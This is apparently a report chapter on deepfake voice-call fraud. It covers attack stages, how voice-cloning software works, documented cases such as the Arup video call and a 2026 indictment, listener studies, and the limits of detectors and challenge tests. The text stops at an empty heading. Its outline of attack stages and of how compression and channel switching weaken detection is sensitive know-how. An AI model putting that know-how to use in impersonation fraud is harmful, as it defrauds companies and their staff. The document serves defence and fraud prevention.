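Suppose a company receives 30 deepfake voice calls in a year and its staff notice six of them. One of the calls they miss leads to a payment of $400,000. In another, the caller persuades the help desk to reset a password, then uses the account to copy customer records. Gartner's survey would count the company once, as a "yes". If the company reported the payment to the FBI, that would add one complaint to the FBI's count, and the complaint would count as AI-related only if someone had worked out that the voice was synthetic and said so. Verizon could count the stolen records as a breach if one of its contributors had the case. The payment alone wouldn't qualify, because Verizon defines a breach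 as the confirmed disclosure of data to an unauthorised party.

Converting one of these counts into another would require knowing how many calls each organisation receives, how many succeed, and how many successful calls people report and correctly attribute to AI. Nobody has good figures for these quantities, so a true rate of 41% of organisations is compatible with 135 complaints.

For a CISO who wants to know whether peers are encountering deepfake voice calls, Gartner's survey is a better guide than Pindrop's because its question is narrower. The FBI's figures suit an argument about money, if the reader treats them as reported losses and not the full cost. Verizon's are the most useful for deciding how much attention phone-based deception deserves relative to other ways into a network. Attackers exploited software vulnerabilities to gain initial access in 31% of breaches, so a company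 would probably be making a mistake if it neglected software updates to fund voice screening.

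## How a deepfake voice call is carried out

A deepfake voice call is usually one step in a longer fraud. In most of the deepfake cases described below, the fraudsters first emailed or texted the victim, then used a fake voice or video to back up the message. The earlier message gave the employee a reason to expect the call from the "chief executive".

### The stages of an attack

| Stage | What the attacker does | Where someone can interrupt it |
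|---|---|---|
| Research | Finds out who can make payments or reset passwords, and whose instructions they follow | The organisation publishes less about finance staff and reporting lines |
| Recording | Collects speech by the person to be imitated, for instance from interviews or conference videos | Rarely possible for executives who speak in public |
| Cloning | Makes a voice clone from the recordings | The company that supplies the software demands proof of the speaker's consent |
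| First contact | Sends an email or text that introduces a story | A filter blocks the message, or the employee reports it |
| Call | Supports the story in the cloned voice | The employee hangs up and rings the real person |
| Request | Asks for a payment, a password reset, a login code or information | Company rules don't let anyone approve the request on the strength of a voice |
| Transfer | Moves the money or uses the account | A second approver or the bank stops the payment, or the security team locks the account |

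The victim's organisation can do little about the first three stages, because the attacker works from public material on his own computer. Its first good chance to intervene comes when the message arrives.

AI has made the research easier. An ethical hacker known as Freaky Clown, who co-founded the security firm Cygenta, told Page that attackers could research 50 people in an organisation, send a convincing phishing email to junior staff and work upwards from there. He gave no figure for how often this happens, but the US indictment of November 2026, discussed below, is consistent with large-scale research. The accused targeted thousands of companies and often approached their accounting departments, according to ABC News' *3 charged in scheme to use AI to impersonate CEOs and attorneys* (2026).

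The first message also gives the victim a reason to keep quiet. *Fake CEOs, stolen millions* (Edelson, 2026) describes one attempt in which a message in the chief executive's name told an employee that he would have to sign a non-disclosure agreement before joining a deal. Real acquisitions often require one, so the demand was plausible. It also discouraged him from mentioning the deal to a colleague, who might have recognised the fraud.

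Sometimes the attacker moves the victim to another channel, for example by sending a text asking to continue on an encrypted messaging app, where the company's filters can't scan the conversation and its security team has no record of it. The attacker also chooses the account or number the victim will use, so a victim who replies there to verify the request reaches the attacker again.

Combining channels seems to help attackers. Page cites a Verizon finding that fake texts combined with voice calls succeeded 40% more often than traditional email phishing. That is a relative increase, so if 5 in 100 people fell for an email, 7 in 100 would fall for the combination. The finding covers calls in any voice, so it can't show how much a cloned voice adds.

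At the request stage, the attacker needs someone willing and able to act. A deceived employee who can't release a large payment alone has to involve someone else, who may not have heard the call. After the transfer, the chances of recovering the money fall quickly, particularly if it crosses a border or the attacker converts it to cryptocurrency.

### How software copies a voice

Many voice-cloning systems start with a speaker encoder, a neural network that turns a recording into a fixed-length list of numbers. The list, often a few hundred numbers long, describes how the voice sounds regardless of the words. Developers train the encoder on clips from thousands of people, adjusting it until two clips of the same person produce similar lists and clips of different people produce dissimilar ones.

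A common measure of similarity is the cosine of the angle between two lists, a and b:

similarity = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

The top of the fraction multiplies the lists number by number and adds up the results. The bottom divides by their lengths, so only their direction matters. In a toy example with three numbers per list, two clips of a finance director give (0.6, 0.8, 0) and (0.8, 0.6, 0). Their similarity is 0.96, close to the maximum of 1. A clip of someone else that gives (0, 0.28, 0.96) has a similarity of only 0.22 to the director's first clip.

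The encoder has already learned from other people how voices vary, so it needs only enough speech from a new person to determine how their voice compares with those. Older methods trained a separate model for each speaker, which took far more audio.

Text-to-speech software can then produce new sentences in the copied voice. It takes written text and the numbers that represent the speaker's voice, predicts how the sound should change from one fraction of a second to the next, and turns that prediction into audio. Some newer systems have no separate speaker encoder. They take the recording as a prompt and continue it with new speech in the same voice, much as a chatbot continues a piece of text.

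In voice conversion, the fraudster speaks live into a microphone. The software separates his words from the sound of his voice as far as it can, then rebuilds the speech with the target's vocal characteristics. The result usually keeps his timing and much of his intonation, and often some of his accent, so the caller can have the chief executive's voice without her way of speaking.

A fraudster using text-to-speech can stay silent, but he needs the right words ready. Voice conversion lets him respond naturally to whatever the victim says, though he has to act convincingly as the person he is impersonating.

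### Whether five seconds of audio is enough

Jessica Barker, Cygenta's other co-founder, said at the 2026 ISC2 Security Congress in Denver that 12 seconds of audio, or even five, can be enough to make a very convincing voice clone. Page reports the claim but cites no test to support it.

Research supports the claim that software can clone a voice from five seconds of audio. In *Neural Codec Language Models are Zero-Shot Text to Speech Synthesizers* (2023), Wang, Chen, Wu and colleagues at Microsoft used three-second recordings to imitate speakers who were not in their system's training data. On a five-point scale of resemblance to the speaker, listeners gave the clones an average of 4.38 and real recordings of the same people 4.5. In January 2026, researchers at Alibaba also reported cloning voices from three seconds of audio.

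The words "very convincingly" are harder to support. The listeners in the Microsoft test compared a clone with a short sample of a stranger's voice, and the speech came from audiobooks, which are clean recordings of people reading aloud. The clones did worse in an automatic comparison than with the listeners, scoring 0.58 for similarity to the speaker, against 0.75 for real speech.

At an ordinary speaking rate of 150 words a minute, a five-second clip contains about 12 words and a 12-second clip contains 30. That can be enough to capture the general sound of a voice, but it includes very little of how someone laughs, hesitates or pronounces a colleague's name. An assistant who speaks to the chief executive every day might notice the difference, but an accountant who has heard her only at the annual staff meeting probably wouldn't. A clip with background noise or two people talking would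 also give a worse result than a clear recording of the same length.

So Barker's figures are a reasonable minimum for a recognisable clone, but a clone made from that little audio may not fool someone who knows the speaker well. The minimum hardly matters for many senior executives, because a single conference talk gives an attacker half an hour of clear speech. It matters more for ordinary employees, whose only public recording may be a voicemail greeting or a short clip on social media.

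### Delay and telephone sound

In conversation, people typically reply after about a fifth of a second. A fraudster using text-to-speech can rarely match that if he has to type, because a 15-word answer takes more than 22 seconds at 40 words a minute. He can prepare likely answers in advance, but an unexpected question will leave him with a long silence or a reply that doesn't fit.

A chatbot can do the writing instead. Speech recognition transcribes the victim's words, the chatbot composes a reply and text-to-speech reads it out. The last step is now very fast. The Alibaba researchers reported a delay of 97 milliseconds before the first audio. The other steps take longer. If the system waits half a second to check that the victim has finished, and the chatbot needs another 400 milliseconds, the total is about one second. That is slow for a face-to-face conversation, but many people on a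 phone call would blame a poor connection.

Voice conversion doesn't require the caller to write anything, but the software must receive a little speech before it can convert it. A longer wait gives the software more context and usually improves the sound. Liu and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, reported in 2025 that their system could convert a speaker into a voice it hadn't been trained on with a delay of 61.4 milliseconds on an ordinary computer processor. The International Telecommunication Union, which sets standards for telephone networks, recommends keeping one-way delay below 150 milliseconds for most calls. The Berkeley system's delay would take up less than half of that limit.

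A real call would be slower than the laboratory figure because the microphone, calling software and network all add delay. Even so, the research gives little reason to assume that a caller who answers promptly is using their own voice.

The telephone helps to hide the remaining faults. A traditional phone line carries only frequencies from roughly 300 to 3,400 hertz, although speech contains useful detail well above that. Losing this detail is part of the reason "s" and "f" are easy to confuse over the phone. The line also removes any faint hiss or metallic edge that the software has left at those higher frequencies, whether it used text-to-speech or voice conversion.

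Text-to-speech can sound too clean, as if recorded in a studio, though the narrow frequency range of a phone line makes this less obvious. Voice conversion can blur consonants when the fraudster talks quickly or someone speaks in the background. On a phone, these errors resemble the gaps and distortion of a weak mobile signal. Teams and Zoom normally carry a wider range of frequencies, which makes both kinds of fault easier to hear.

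Phone audio limits the attacker too. If the attacker's only recording of the target is a phone call, the software has to guess the frequencies missing from it. The clone may sound normal on another phone call but dull in a video meeting.

### Calls for money

#### The 2026 indictment

On 5 November 2026, US prosecutors in New York unsealed an indictment of Jacob Soall, Sharon Hazan and Guy Sheetrit. According to the US Department of Justice's *Three Foreign Nationals Arrested And Charged With Scheme To Use Super Intelligence* (2026), authorities had arrested Soall and Hazan in Spain and Sheetrit in the United Kingdom between June and September, and extradition requests were pending. "Super intelligence" in the title is the US government's current term for AI and does not imply that the men had an unusually powerful system.

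ABC News' *Trio used AI to impersonate corporate execs* (2026) describes an alleged fraud that ran from July 2024 to February 2026. Someone posing as the chief executive wrote to an employee asking for help with a confidential transaction. Edelson reports that they sometimes used an electronic signature service such as DocuSign before arranging a phone or video call. Prosecutors say the group used AI on those calls to imitate the executive's voice and sometimes their face.

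The false chief executive then told the employee to contact lawyers at a large international firm. Those lawyers were impostors too, and one of them eventually gave the payment instructions. Hearing the same story from a second person felt like independent confirmation to the employee, even though the false chief executive had referred him to that person.

Markovic (2026) reports in *Trio accused of using deepfake CEOs and bogus lawyers to scam businesses* that Soall mainly played British lawyers. Soall's handwritten script, "Lawyer Call", included lines to discourage victims from discussing the calls with colleagues.

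Prosecutors say the group took more than $129 million. The six victims they list, including two US hospital systems and a pet food company, lost between $2.7 million and $11.6 million each, or $31.9 million in total. If the unlisted victims lost similar amounts on average, about 24 companies lost money. The group allegedly targeted thousands, and even if that means only 2,000, little more than 1% of them would have lost money. The unlisted losses could be much smaller or larger, but most of the approaches must have failed.

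Edelson describes a near miss at a New York investment firm in October 2024. Fraudsters convinced an employee to authorise a transfer of $2.85 million, but the fraud failed at the last stage, when the firm's operations department stopped the transfer.

These are still allegations. A US grand jury needs only probable cause to indict, a far lower standard than proof at trial. Lawyers for Soall and Sheetrit did not immediately respond to the Associated Press's request for comment, and it was unclear whether Hazan had a lawyer.

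The public evidence that AI was used is thinner than the headlines suggest. Bot Mutiny's *Three Men Charged With Using AI to Impersonate CEOs and Lawyers* (2026) points out that the Justice Department's release doesn't identify the software or explain how the imitation worked. Prosecutors may have recordings or seized computers that settle the matter, but the release doesn't describe any. The allegation is strongest for the chief executives, whose voices the employees might have known. Prosecutors also say the men used AI to imitate lawyers, but Soall's script would have worked just as well in his own voice.

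#### The Hong Kong video call

The best-known earlier case, in early 2024, involved video. An employee in the Hong Kong office of the engineering firm Arup received a message about a "confidential transaction" that appeared to come from the firm's chief financial officer in the United Kingdom, according to Dezeen. After a video conference, the employee sent the fraudsters HK$200 million (about $25.6 million) in 15 transfers to five Hong Kong bank accounts.

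Fortune (2024) reports that he had been suspicious at first but put his doubts aside. He discovered the fraud only when he checked with head office, about a week after the first contact. The transfers averaged about $1.7 million each, so checking any of them could have limited the loss.

Police said that everyone on the call except the victim was a fake, according to *Generative AI is increasingly being used to defraud businesses of big money* (Lazzaro, 2024). A senior officer told reporters that the fraudsters had made the videos in advance from public footage on YouTube, and that the fakes had no dialogue with the victim (Hong Kong Free Press, 2024). The criminals therefore needed a meeting in which a junior participant would listen and not ask much, but they didn't need live voice conversion or quick answers.

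The evidence of AI use is stronger here than in the indictment. The police explained where the source material came from, and Arup confirmed to Fortune that the fraudsters used "fake voices and images". This finding comes from investigators and the victim, not a court. Police had made no arrests when they described the case in February 2024, and their investigation was still open in May.

### Calls for access

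A caller who wants access to an employee's account can ask the IT help desk to reset the password. If the account also needs a second proof of identity, such as a code sent to a phone, the caller asks the desk to reset that too. This abuses account recovery, the process that restores access for people who have lost a password or device.

In July 2025 the American household products company Clorox sued Cognizant, the contractor that ran its help desk, over such an attack in August 2023. Its detailed complaint quotes recorded calls in which someone posing as an employee said he had no password, and a help-desk agent gave him one. Clorox alleges that agents also reset the employee's additional login protection without properly checking who was calling. The caller then allegedly took over the account of a second employee, who worked in IT security, in the same way.

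Cognizant disputes that it was responsible for the attack and says Clorox hired it only for a narrow range of help-desk services, but the call recordings make the method fairly clear.

Clorox's complaint does not allege that the caller's voice was synthetic. According to Clorox, the caller got the password by asking for it. The agent had no reason to know how the real employee sounded, so even a perfect voice clone would have added little.

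### Messages for information

In May 2025 the FBI warned that criminals had been impersonating senior US officials in texts and AI-generated voice messages since April. Many of the recipients were current or former government officials, or their contacts. The criminals first tried to build rapport, then in some cases sent a malicious link that supposedly led to another messaging platform. Access to one person's account gave the criminals trusted contact details for their next targets.

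Seven months later, the FBI's *Senior U.S. Officials Continue to be Impersonated in Malicious Messaging Campaign* (2025) dated the activity back to at least 2023 and described the approach in more detail. The impostor usually began with a text on a subject the recipient knew well, then almost immediately asked to move to an app such as Signal or WhatsApp. There, the impostor might ask about trade and security policy, offer a meeting with the president, or mention a possible seat on a company's board.

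The impostors also asked for passport copies, wire transfers and introductions to other people. One request was for an authentication code that would let them sync their own device with the victim's contact list. Reading out a short number might seem harmless, but it could expose everyone on that list to the same trick.

The campaign used voice messages, at least in the part where the FBI specifically mentions AI. The sender could write the words in advance, generate the audio several times and send the best version. Delays in generating the audio wouldn't matter, and the sender wouldn't need to answer questions. A cloned voice is therefore easiest to use in a voice message, although the recipient can replay the message and listen more carefully than on a live call.

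The FBI states as fact that AI-generated voices were used, which deserves some weight because it has access to victims and their messages. But it published no recordings or technical analysis, and it did not immediately tell Reuters how many people had received the messages (Vicens, 2025, *Malicious actors use AI to pose as senior US officials, FBI says*). The warnings establish that the method is in use against important targets, but not how often it works or what share of the messages contained a cloned voice.

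### Why many callers need no clone

A cloned voice helps the attacker only if the victim has some idea how the real person sounds. A help-desk agent who supports 20,000 employees will recognise very few of their voices. Someone in accounts may never have spoken to the company's outside lawyer, and a new employee may not know the chief executive's voice.

Fraudsters impersonated executives by phone before AI voices were available to them. An older Fox News report, which doesn't mention voice cloning, described Israeli suspects who allegedly rang companies in Europe, claimed to be senior executives and told staff to transfer large sums. Criminals elsewhere used the same method, known as the "fake-CEO scam". An employee in a distant subsidiary would have been more likely to recognise the executive's name than the voice.

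Callers persuade their victims mostly with information. A caller who knows an employee's job title, manager and staff number seems to be that employee to someone who can check him only against a database entry. He can explain away anything that is missing by saying, for instance, that he is ringing from an unfamiliar number because he lost his phone, or that he cannot use the normal payment process because he is working on a secret acquisition.

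AI can still help an attacker without copying a particular person's voice. A male caller who wants to pass as a female employee could use voice conversion to sound like a woman of about the right age, and he would not need a recording of the real employee. This would be a deepfake voice call in the broad sense, but there would be no copy of the employee's voice for a colleague to recognise.

A true clone is most useful against people who know the voice and act on it, such as a finance director who speaks to the chief executive every week. It is also useful when a victim doubts the first message and asks for a call to check, because the cloned voice can remove those doubts. A video meeting similarly reassured Arup's employee, who then made 15 payments.

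## Telling a fake voice from a real one

Employees can't reliably recognise a cloned voice during a call. Good detection software does better, but it makes more mistakes on call audio than on laboratory recordings. Fake calls are so rare that most of the software's alerts will be false unless the company screens only a small group of risky calls.

"Is this voice fake?" can mean either whether software produced the voice or whether the speaker is who they claim to be. The answers can differ, because an impostor can use their own human voice, and an executive who has lost her speech to illness can talk through an authorised voice clone. An employee deciding about a payment needs to know who is calling, but most experiments and most detection software only address whether the voice is synthetic.

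### Listening experiments

In *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025) tested the two judgements on separate groups of listeners. They cloned the voices of 220 American speakers with the commercial service ElevenLabs, using only two of each speaker's recordings.

In the identity test, 304 people heard pairs of clips and said whether the same person was speaking in both. Nobody had told them that some of the voices might be synthetic. When both clips were real recordings of one person, the median listener answered "same" every time. When one clip was a clone of the other speaker, the median listener answered "same" 83% of the time, compared with 11% for two different people with similar voices. A clone passed as the real person about seven times as often as a similar-sounding human did, which roughly measures how much cloning helps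 an impostor. These listeners heard the two clips back to back, whereas an employee on the phone has to compare the caller with a memory.

The other 300 people heard one clip at a time and judged whether it was real or AI-generated. They correctly identified 67% of the real voices and 61% of the clones, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. About a fifth did no better than chance on the clones. Longer clips and unscripted speech made the task somewhat easier. This is mildly encouraging, because phone calls offer unscripted speech and last longer than the clips, which averaged only about five seconds.

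Listeners did worse in *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic* (Lavan, Irvine and colleagues, 2025). Fifty British listeners heard single sentences from 40 real speakers and from clones of the same 40 people. They labelled 62% of the real voices and 58% of the clones "human". The researchers also calculated d-prime, which measures how well people separate two categories regardless of which answer they favour. Zero means they can't separate them at all, and the listeners' average of 0.10 was not significantly above zero.

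Before the test, Lavan and colleagues regenerated clones with audible faults and cut breaths and hesitations from both the real recordings and the clones. A fraudster on a live call can't be as selective, so a live clone may be easier to detect than these were.

In *2026 will be the year you get fooled by a deepfake*, the deepfake researcher Lyu (2025) wrote that voice cloning had crossed the "indistinguishable threshold". Lavan's results support this claim for short, clean sentences spoken by strangers. Barrington's listeners had some ability to tell cloned voices from real ones, but far too little to protect a payment.

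*Eroding Trust in Real Speech* (Müller and Choong, 2026) reports the largest experiment, an online game that collected 35,532 judgements from 1,768 people. Players recognised 71.2% of the fakes, which came from 138 speech generators, compared with 72.9% in a 2021 version of the game with 13 older generators. The rate differed greatly between generators. Players recognised only 61.3% of fakes from commercial services, almost exactly Barrington's figure for ElevenLabs clones.

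Accuracy on real voices fell much more, from 72.7% to 64.1%. Müller and Choong conclude that people have become more suspicious of genuine speech. They may be right, but the experiment doesn't rule out other causes. The 2026 game took its real clips from three collections, one of which contains audio from online videos, and some of those clips may have sounded odd. Better fakes also seem to make people doubt real voices, even within a single sitting. In another of Lavan's experiments, listeners labelled the same 40 real voices "human" 81% of the time when the synthetic voices around them were less convincing.

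In both Barrington's experiment and the 2026 game, people listening for fakes mistook about a third of the real voices for fakes, which makes it more likely that Gartner's 41% includes false alarms.

### Familiarity, warnings and practice

Knowing the speaker probably helps, but the evidence is thin. For *Creation and Detection of German Voice Deepfakes* (2021), Barnekow and colleagues cloned a professor's voice and tested several groups, including people who knew him and people who didn't. Listeners recognised 37% of the fakes overall, with group results ranging from 27% to 63%. The researchers suggested that one group of students did well because they knew his voice and were more motivated. The experiment can't separate the effect of familiarity from that of motivation, and the software is five years old.

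*Perception and Social Evaluation of Cloned and Recorded Voices* reports a later experiment with pairs of friends, in which 47 people rated recordings and clones of their own voice and their friend's, and 47 strangers rated the same clips. People who knew the voices found the clones less trustworthy than the recordings, or about equally trustworthy, while strangers tended to rate the clones higher. Friends may therefore notice that something is slightly off. But the experiment didn't test whether they could identify fakes, and an employee who feels vaguely uneasy about the boss's voice may still follow the caller's instructions.

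Warnings seem to help less. Erscoi and Kinnunen (2026), in *I Hear, Therefore I Trust*, asked 47 people to mark the parts of 20 clips that sounded artificial. They told some participants that a malicious group was targeting the platform's users, and told the others they were evaluating a promising new technology. The warning had no overall effect on accuracy. But both groups already knew they were listening for artificial speech, so a warning might still help someone who would otherwise suspect nothing.

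Participants also marked less than half of the fully synthetic speech as fake. This figure understates their ability to spot fakes because the researchers scored each fifth of a second separately. Someone who correctly suspected a clip but flagged only one odd moment would have scored badly.

Practice produces small gains at best. *A survey of AI-generated voices and their detection* (2026) reports that in a 2023 experiment by Mai and colleagues, listeners who had heard examples of deepfakes beforehand did only slightly better. Players of Müller and Choong's game learned the right answer after every clip. They were right 67% of the time in their first five rounds and 71% after more than 15, and did not improve further after about 20. Practice may not explain all of that gain, because most players dropped out along the way and those who stayed may have been better from the start.

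Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Short-Term Perceptual Training Modulates Neural Responses to Deepfake Speech*, gave 30 Mandarin speakers about 12 minutes of training with clips labelled "human" or "AI". Their ability to tell the best clones from real voices, measured by d-prime, went from 0.27 to 0.34, which was not a significant change. Brain recordings showed different responses to real and synthetic speech after the training, so longer training might achieve more. The listeners clearly became readier to answer "AI", but they may have learned to expect fakes because two-thirds of the training clips were synthetic. A similar course could make a company's staff distrust more callers without making them better at identifying the fake ones.

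Distraction may affect people's ability to detect a fake voice less than one would expect. In *Does Cognitive Load Affect Human Accuracy in Detecting Voice-Based Deepfakes?* (Gohsen, Libera and colleagues, 2026), 30 people tried to detect cloned newsreaders' voices while doing a simple memory task, which didn't generally make them less accurate. But that task is much less stressful than a call from a chief executive demanding a transfer before the bank closes.

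### How a software detector works

A detector first turns sound into numbers, called features. It might cut the audio into short frames and measure each frame's energy in dozens of frequency bands. Some detectors use features with a physical meaning, such as formants, the resonances of the vocal tract that change from one vowel to the next. Many recent detectors take their features from a large neural network that has learned general patterns of speech from other recordings.

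Developers then train a classifier on many clips labelled real or fake. The classifier learns which combinations of features are typical of each. Given a new clip, it produces a score. Delgado, Ramondetti and colleagues (2025), in *On Deepfake Voice Detection*, describe Microsoft detectors whose classifiers have one output for "fake" and one for "real". The score is half the difference:

score = 0.5 × (fake output − real output)

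If the outputs are 3 and −1, the score is 2. A higher score means the clip looks more like the fakes in the training data, but the score doesn't translate directly into a percentage chance that the caller is fake.

Someone has to choose a detector's threshold, the score above which it raises an alert. A low threshold catches more fakes but also flags more real voices. Researchers often summarise a detector by its equal error rate, the error rate at the threshold where the share of fakes it misses equals the share of real voices it flags. A lower rate is better, and random guessing gives 50%.

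The equal error rate can make a detector look better than it would be in use, because few companies could accept the threshold at which it is measured. On one standard collection of recordings, the system that Delgado and colleagues favoured had an equal error rate of 3.8%. When they set the threshold so that it flagged only 1% of real voices as fake, it missed 33.8% of the fakes.

### From laboratory recordings to calls

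Detectors are trained on the fakes available to their developers, and criminals can use newer ones. Müller and Choong's detector correctly classified 94.5% of the clips in their game, far more than the players did. But it was trained on both public and private recordings, and the game's clips were largely public, so its training data may have included fakes from many of the same generators. Its accuracy fell to about 84% on two modern families of generator.

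Phone networks and meeting software compress speech, suppress noise, cancel echoes and lose some data. These changes can remove the small irregularities that a detector relies on.

*Exposing and Mitigating Neural Codec Vulnerabilities in Audio Deepfake Detection* (2026) shows that the effects of non-laboratory recordings and compression add up. A baseline detector had an error rate of 0.34% on a well-known laboratory collection from 2019 and 8.28% on recordings from outside the laboratory. When those outside recordings were heavily compressed, to 12 kilobits per second, the error rate reached 25.13%.

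A detector that uses more acoustic features can lose its advantage when audio is compressed for a phone call. In *Which Acoustic Features Survive Compression?*, Sukhdeve, Storey and Imtiaz (2026) compared a detector that used 36 features with one that used only four, all based on the lowest formant. Their equal error rates were 9.5% and 17.0% on clean recordings, and 23.5% and 22.9% after telephone-style compression. Both detectors are weak by current standards, but the comparison suggests that phone compression removes many of the useful cues in a clean recording.

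Compression can also make real voices seem fake. *Neural Audio Codec for Robust Audio Deepfake Detection* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2026) found that two AI-based compression methods, at low data rates, mainly made detectors worse at recognising genuine speech. If ordinary call compression did the same, a colleague on a poor connection could set off an alert.

In *RTCFake*, the most direct test for calls over meeting and chat software, Xue, Yi and colleagues (2026) sent real and synthetic speech through seven services, including Zoom and Telegram, and recorded the output. They then trained the same type of detector separately on each of eight public speech collections. The equal error rates on the new recordings ran from about 34% to 50%, so the worst version did no better than chance. The detectors also did badly on the original files, before any transmission, so most of the failure came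 from unfamiliar speech and not from the call software.

Another version, which the researchers trained on their own clean recordings, isolates the effect of the call. Its equal error rate was 5.4% on clean files but 13.8% on transmitted ones. Training on paired clean and transmitted recordings cut the error rate on transmitted files to 6.8%. A buyer should therefore ask a vendor for results on the company's own calling system.

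Delgado and colleagues ran the test closest to a real fraud. Eighty people role-played legitimate and fraudulent calls to bank call-centre agents, using ten speech generators and at least 16 types of phone. Detectors trained only on ordinary research datasets did far worse on these calls than in the laboratory. They did much better when the training data also included synthetic speech that had passed through real phone calls. With the threshold set to wrongly flag 1% of real voices, the favoured system then caught 88.2% of fakes fed directly into the phone and 76.3% of those played to it through a loudspeaker. These are good results, but role-players have less reason than criminals to try to evade the detector.

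In May 2026, Help Net Security's *Deepfake detection is losing ground to generative models* covered research on this problem at the Vector Institute in Toronto. The underlying paper appears to be *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026), in which Ho, Khushu and Raza argue that a detector that scores well on a benchmark prevents fraud only if it also works on new generators and real channels, and if the detection changes what the victim does. Even a perfect detector would fail if its alert came after the payment or if the employee ignored it.

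Much of their case against current detectors concerns video cues, such as flicker between frames and unnatural blinking. Their warning that compression may remove cues applies most directly to voice, and the tests above support it.

### Why most alerts are false

Suppose a company receives 10,000 calls, five of them fake. Its detector flags 95% of the fake calls (its sensitivity) and leaves 98% of the genuine calls unflagged (its specificity).

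- Correct alerts: 5 × 0.95 = 4.75
- False alerts: 9,995 × 0.02 = 199.9

The detector raises about 205 alerts, and about five of them are right. An employee who has checked 20 alerts and found a genuine caller each time will be tempted to ignore the next one.

The detector in this example is better than most of those above. But genuine calls outnumber fakes by almost 2,000 to one, so even a small error rate on genuine calls produces far more false alerts than correct ones. Employees would do much worse. If they rejected real voices as often as Barrington's listeners did, they would challenge more than 3,200 genuine callers to catch three fakes.

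Suppose that 200 of the 10,000 callers, including four of the five fakes, ask for something risky, such as a payment or a password reset. The table shows how the result changes if the company screens only those 200. It also gives the results for the Microsoft system, using its 76.3% detection rate for loudspeaker playback and its 1% false-alarm rate.

| Calls screened | Detector | Alerts | Correct alerts | Share of alerts that are right |
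|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 10,000 | 95% sensitivity, 98% specificity | 205 | 4.8 | 2% |
| 200 high-risk | 95% sensitivity, 98% specificity | 7.7 | 3.8 | 49% |
| All 10,000 | Microsoft, phone role-play | 104 | 3.8 | 4% |
| 200 high-risk | Microsoft, phone role-play | 5.0 | 3.1 | 61% |

With the first detector, the company gets about eight alerts instead of 205, and half of them are correct. But the company never screens the fifth fake call, which may have been an attempt to collect names or win someone's trust before a later request. For most companies this is still worthwhile, because staff can investigate eight alerts properly.

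Ho and colleagues consider a hypothetical 100,000 interactions, of which 100 are attacks. If a defence stops 90% of the attacks and interrupts 1% of legitimate interactions, only 8.3% of its interventions are against attacks. If it interrupts 0.1% of legitimate interactions instead, that share rises to 47.4%. A vendor's claim of "99% accuracy" is therefore of little use without the false-alarm rate and a realistic estimate of how many calls are fake.

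### Making the caller perform a task

A detector normally analyses whatever the caller says. In a challenge-response test, the caller has to do something on request that is easy for a person but hard for a cloning system, such as humming a tune. If the caller is using live voice conversion, the response should be distorted, making the fake easier for software or the listener to notice.

In *Deepfake CAPTCHA*, Yasur, Frankovits and colleagues (2023) built a test for audio calls that asks the caller to do a task, such as humming. It checks whether the response sounds real, whether the caller did the task, whether they did it in time, and whether the voice still matches the one from earlier in the call. The last check is meant to stop a fraudster from switching off the voice-conversion software and humming in his own voice. Against two of the best live voice-conversion systems the researchers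 could find, the test was 91% to 100% accurate, depending on the task, compared with 71% accuracy without a challenge.

Another system, *PITCH* (2024), gives the caller a task suited to the detector. If the detector is good at identifying flat or robotic speech, the caller might have to sound happy.

These results may not last, because they depend on what cloning systems did badly at the time. Yasur and colleagues explained that the systems produced other sounds badly because developers had trained them on normal speech, but developers can add singing and laughter to the training data. Speed is also less of an obstacle. In 2023 the researchers counted a delay of up to one second as real time, far longer than the Berkeley system needed two years later. An attacker might also target the checking software, and *D-CAPTCHA++* (2024) examines how well the test withstands imperceptible changes to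 the audio designed to fool it.

Yasur and colleagues expected their approach to outlast ordinary detection because defenders can keep inventing tasks and no attacker can train for all of them. The argument is reasonable, but a finance director will be willing to perform only a limited range of tasks on a work call. The 91% to 100% figure shouldn't be quoted as a success rate against 2026 systems.

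A task can also be useless. *Not All Challenges Are Equal* (2026) tested whether gestures on video calls help detect live face swaps. The gestures improved detection overall, but in some cases they helped little or not at all. Companies often choose such tasks by intuition, according to the paper.

Passing a task such as humming doesn't establish who is calling, because a human impostor can hum too. Only a comparison with a trusted recording of the real person could expose the impostor. *Ultrasound Watermark* (2026) describes a related trick against tests for a live speaker, in which the attacker talks into the phone to pass the test while feeding cloned speech into the call.

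A challenge can avoid this race if it relies on a secret. In *CallShield* (2026), the two ends of the call share a secret key. One side sends a new random number, and the other uses the key to calculate a reply, which the system hides in the call's audio. A better voice clone doesn't help an attacker who lacks the key. But both sides need the software and the key before the call.

### Listening for tell-tale signs

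Gartner's view was that the familiar signs of a fake voice are becoming less reliable, and the experiments mostly support this. Kobie's ITPro article on the Gartner survey was nonetheless billed in its headline as explaining "how to spot the tell-tale signs".

Gohsen and colleagues reviewed 12 earlier papers and collected the signs that listeners said they used to tell fake voices from real ones. These included background noise or a strange echo in the recording, flat or robotic intonation, mispronounced words, and odd pauses or breathing. Erscoi and Kinnunen point out that people still rely on robotic speech and abnormal pauses, even though modern systems no longer reliably produce them. Real callers also have many of these faults. A tired colleague may speak in a monotone, and a bad line can make anyone sound metallic.

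An employee still has good reason to stop if the "chief executive" sounds robotic or takes four seconds to answer every question, but a natural-sounding voice is hardly any reason to continue. Training that presents a checklist of vocal faults risks teaching employees to trust a caller who shows none of them.

Signs of fraud in the request are more promising than signs in the voice. Ho and colleagues suggest checking whether the caller has the authority to make the request, whether the conversation departs from normal procedure, and whether the caller applies more pressure when the employee tries to verify the request. A caller who demands secrecy and refuses verification is suspicious whether or not the voice is synthetic, so these signs also apply to human impostors. The researchers acknowledge that the signs remain largely untested on deepfake calls, and genuine executives who are rude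 or in a hurry can show some of them too.

### What an alert is still good for

An alert is a good reason to delay a risky request and verify it through another channel, for instance by calling back. Since about half of the alerts on high-risk calls in the example are false, the employee shouldn't accuse the caller or treat the alert as proof of fraud. The alert has to arrive before the money is transferred, which seems feasible because Delgado and colleagues tested their system on two to 15 seconds of speech. Ho and colleagues recommend giving the employee an easy way to verify the caller at that moment, instead of a confidence score to interpret.

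Alerts can also help after a call. A security team with hundreds of recordings can use the scores to decide which ones a specialist should examine first. A false alarm then takes some of the specialist's time but doesn't interrupt anyone else's work.

The absence of an alert is much less useful. With the Microsoft figures, about one in 200 of the high-risk calls that raised no alert would still be fake, which is too many if each call could release a million dollars. The figure also leaves out human impostors, whose voices a perfect detector would classify as real. A company that lets staff skip verification whenever the software raises no alert could therefore be less safe than it was without the software.

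## Verifying a request made by voice

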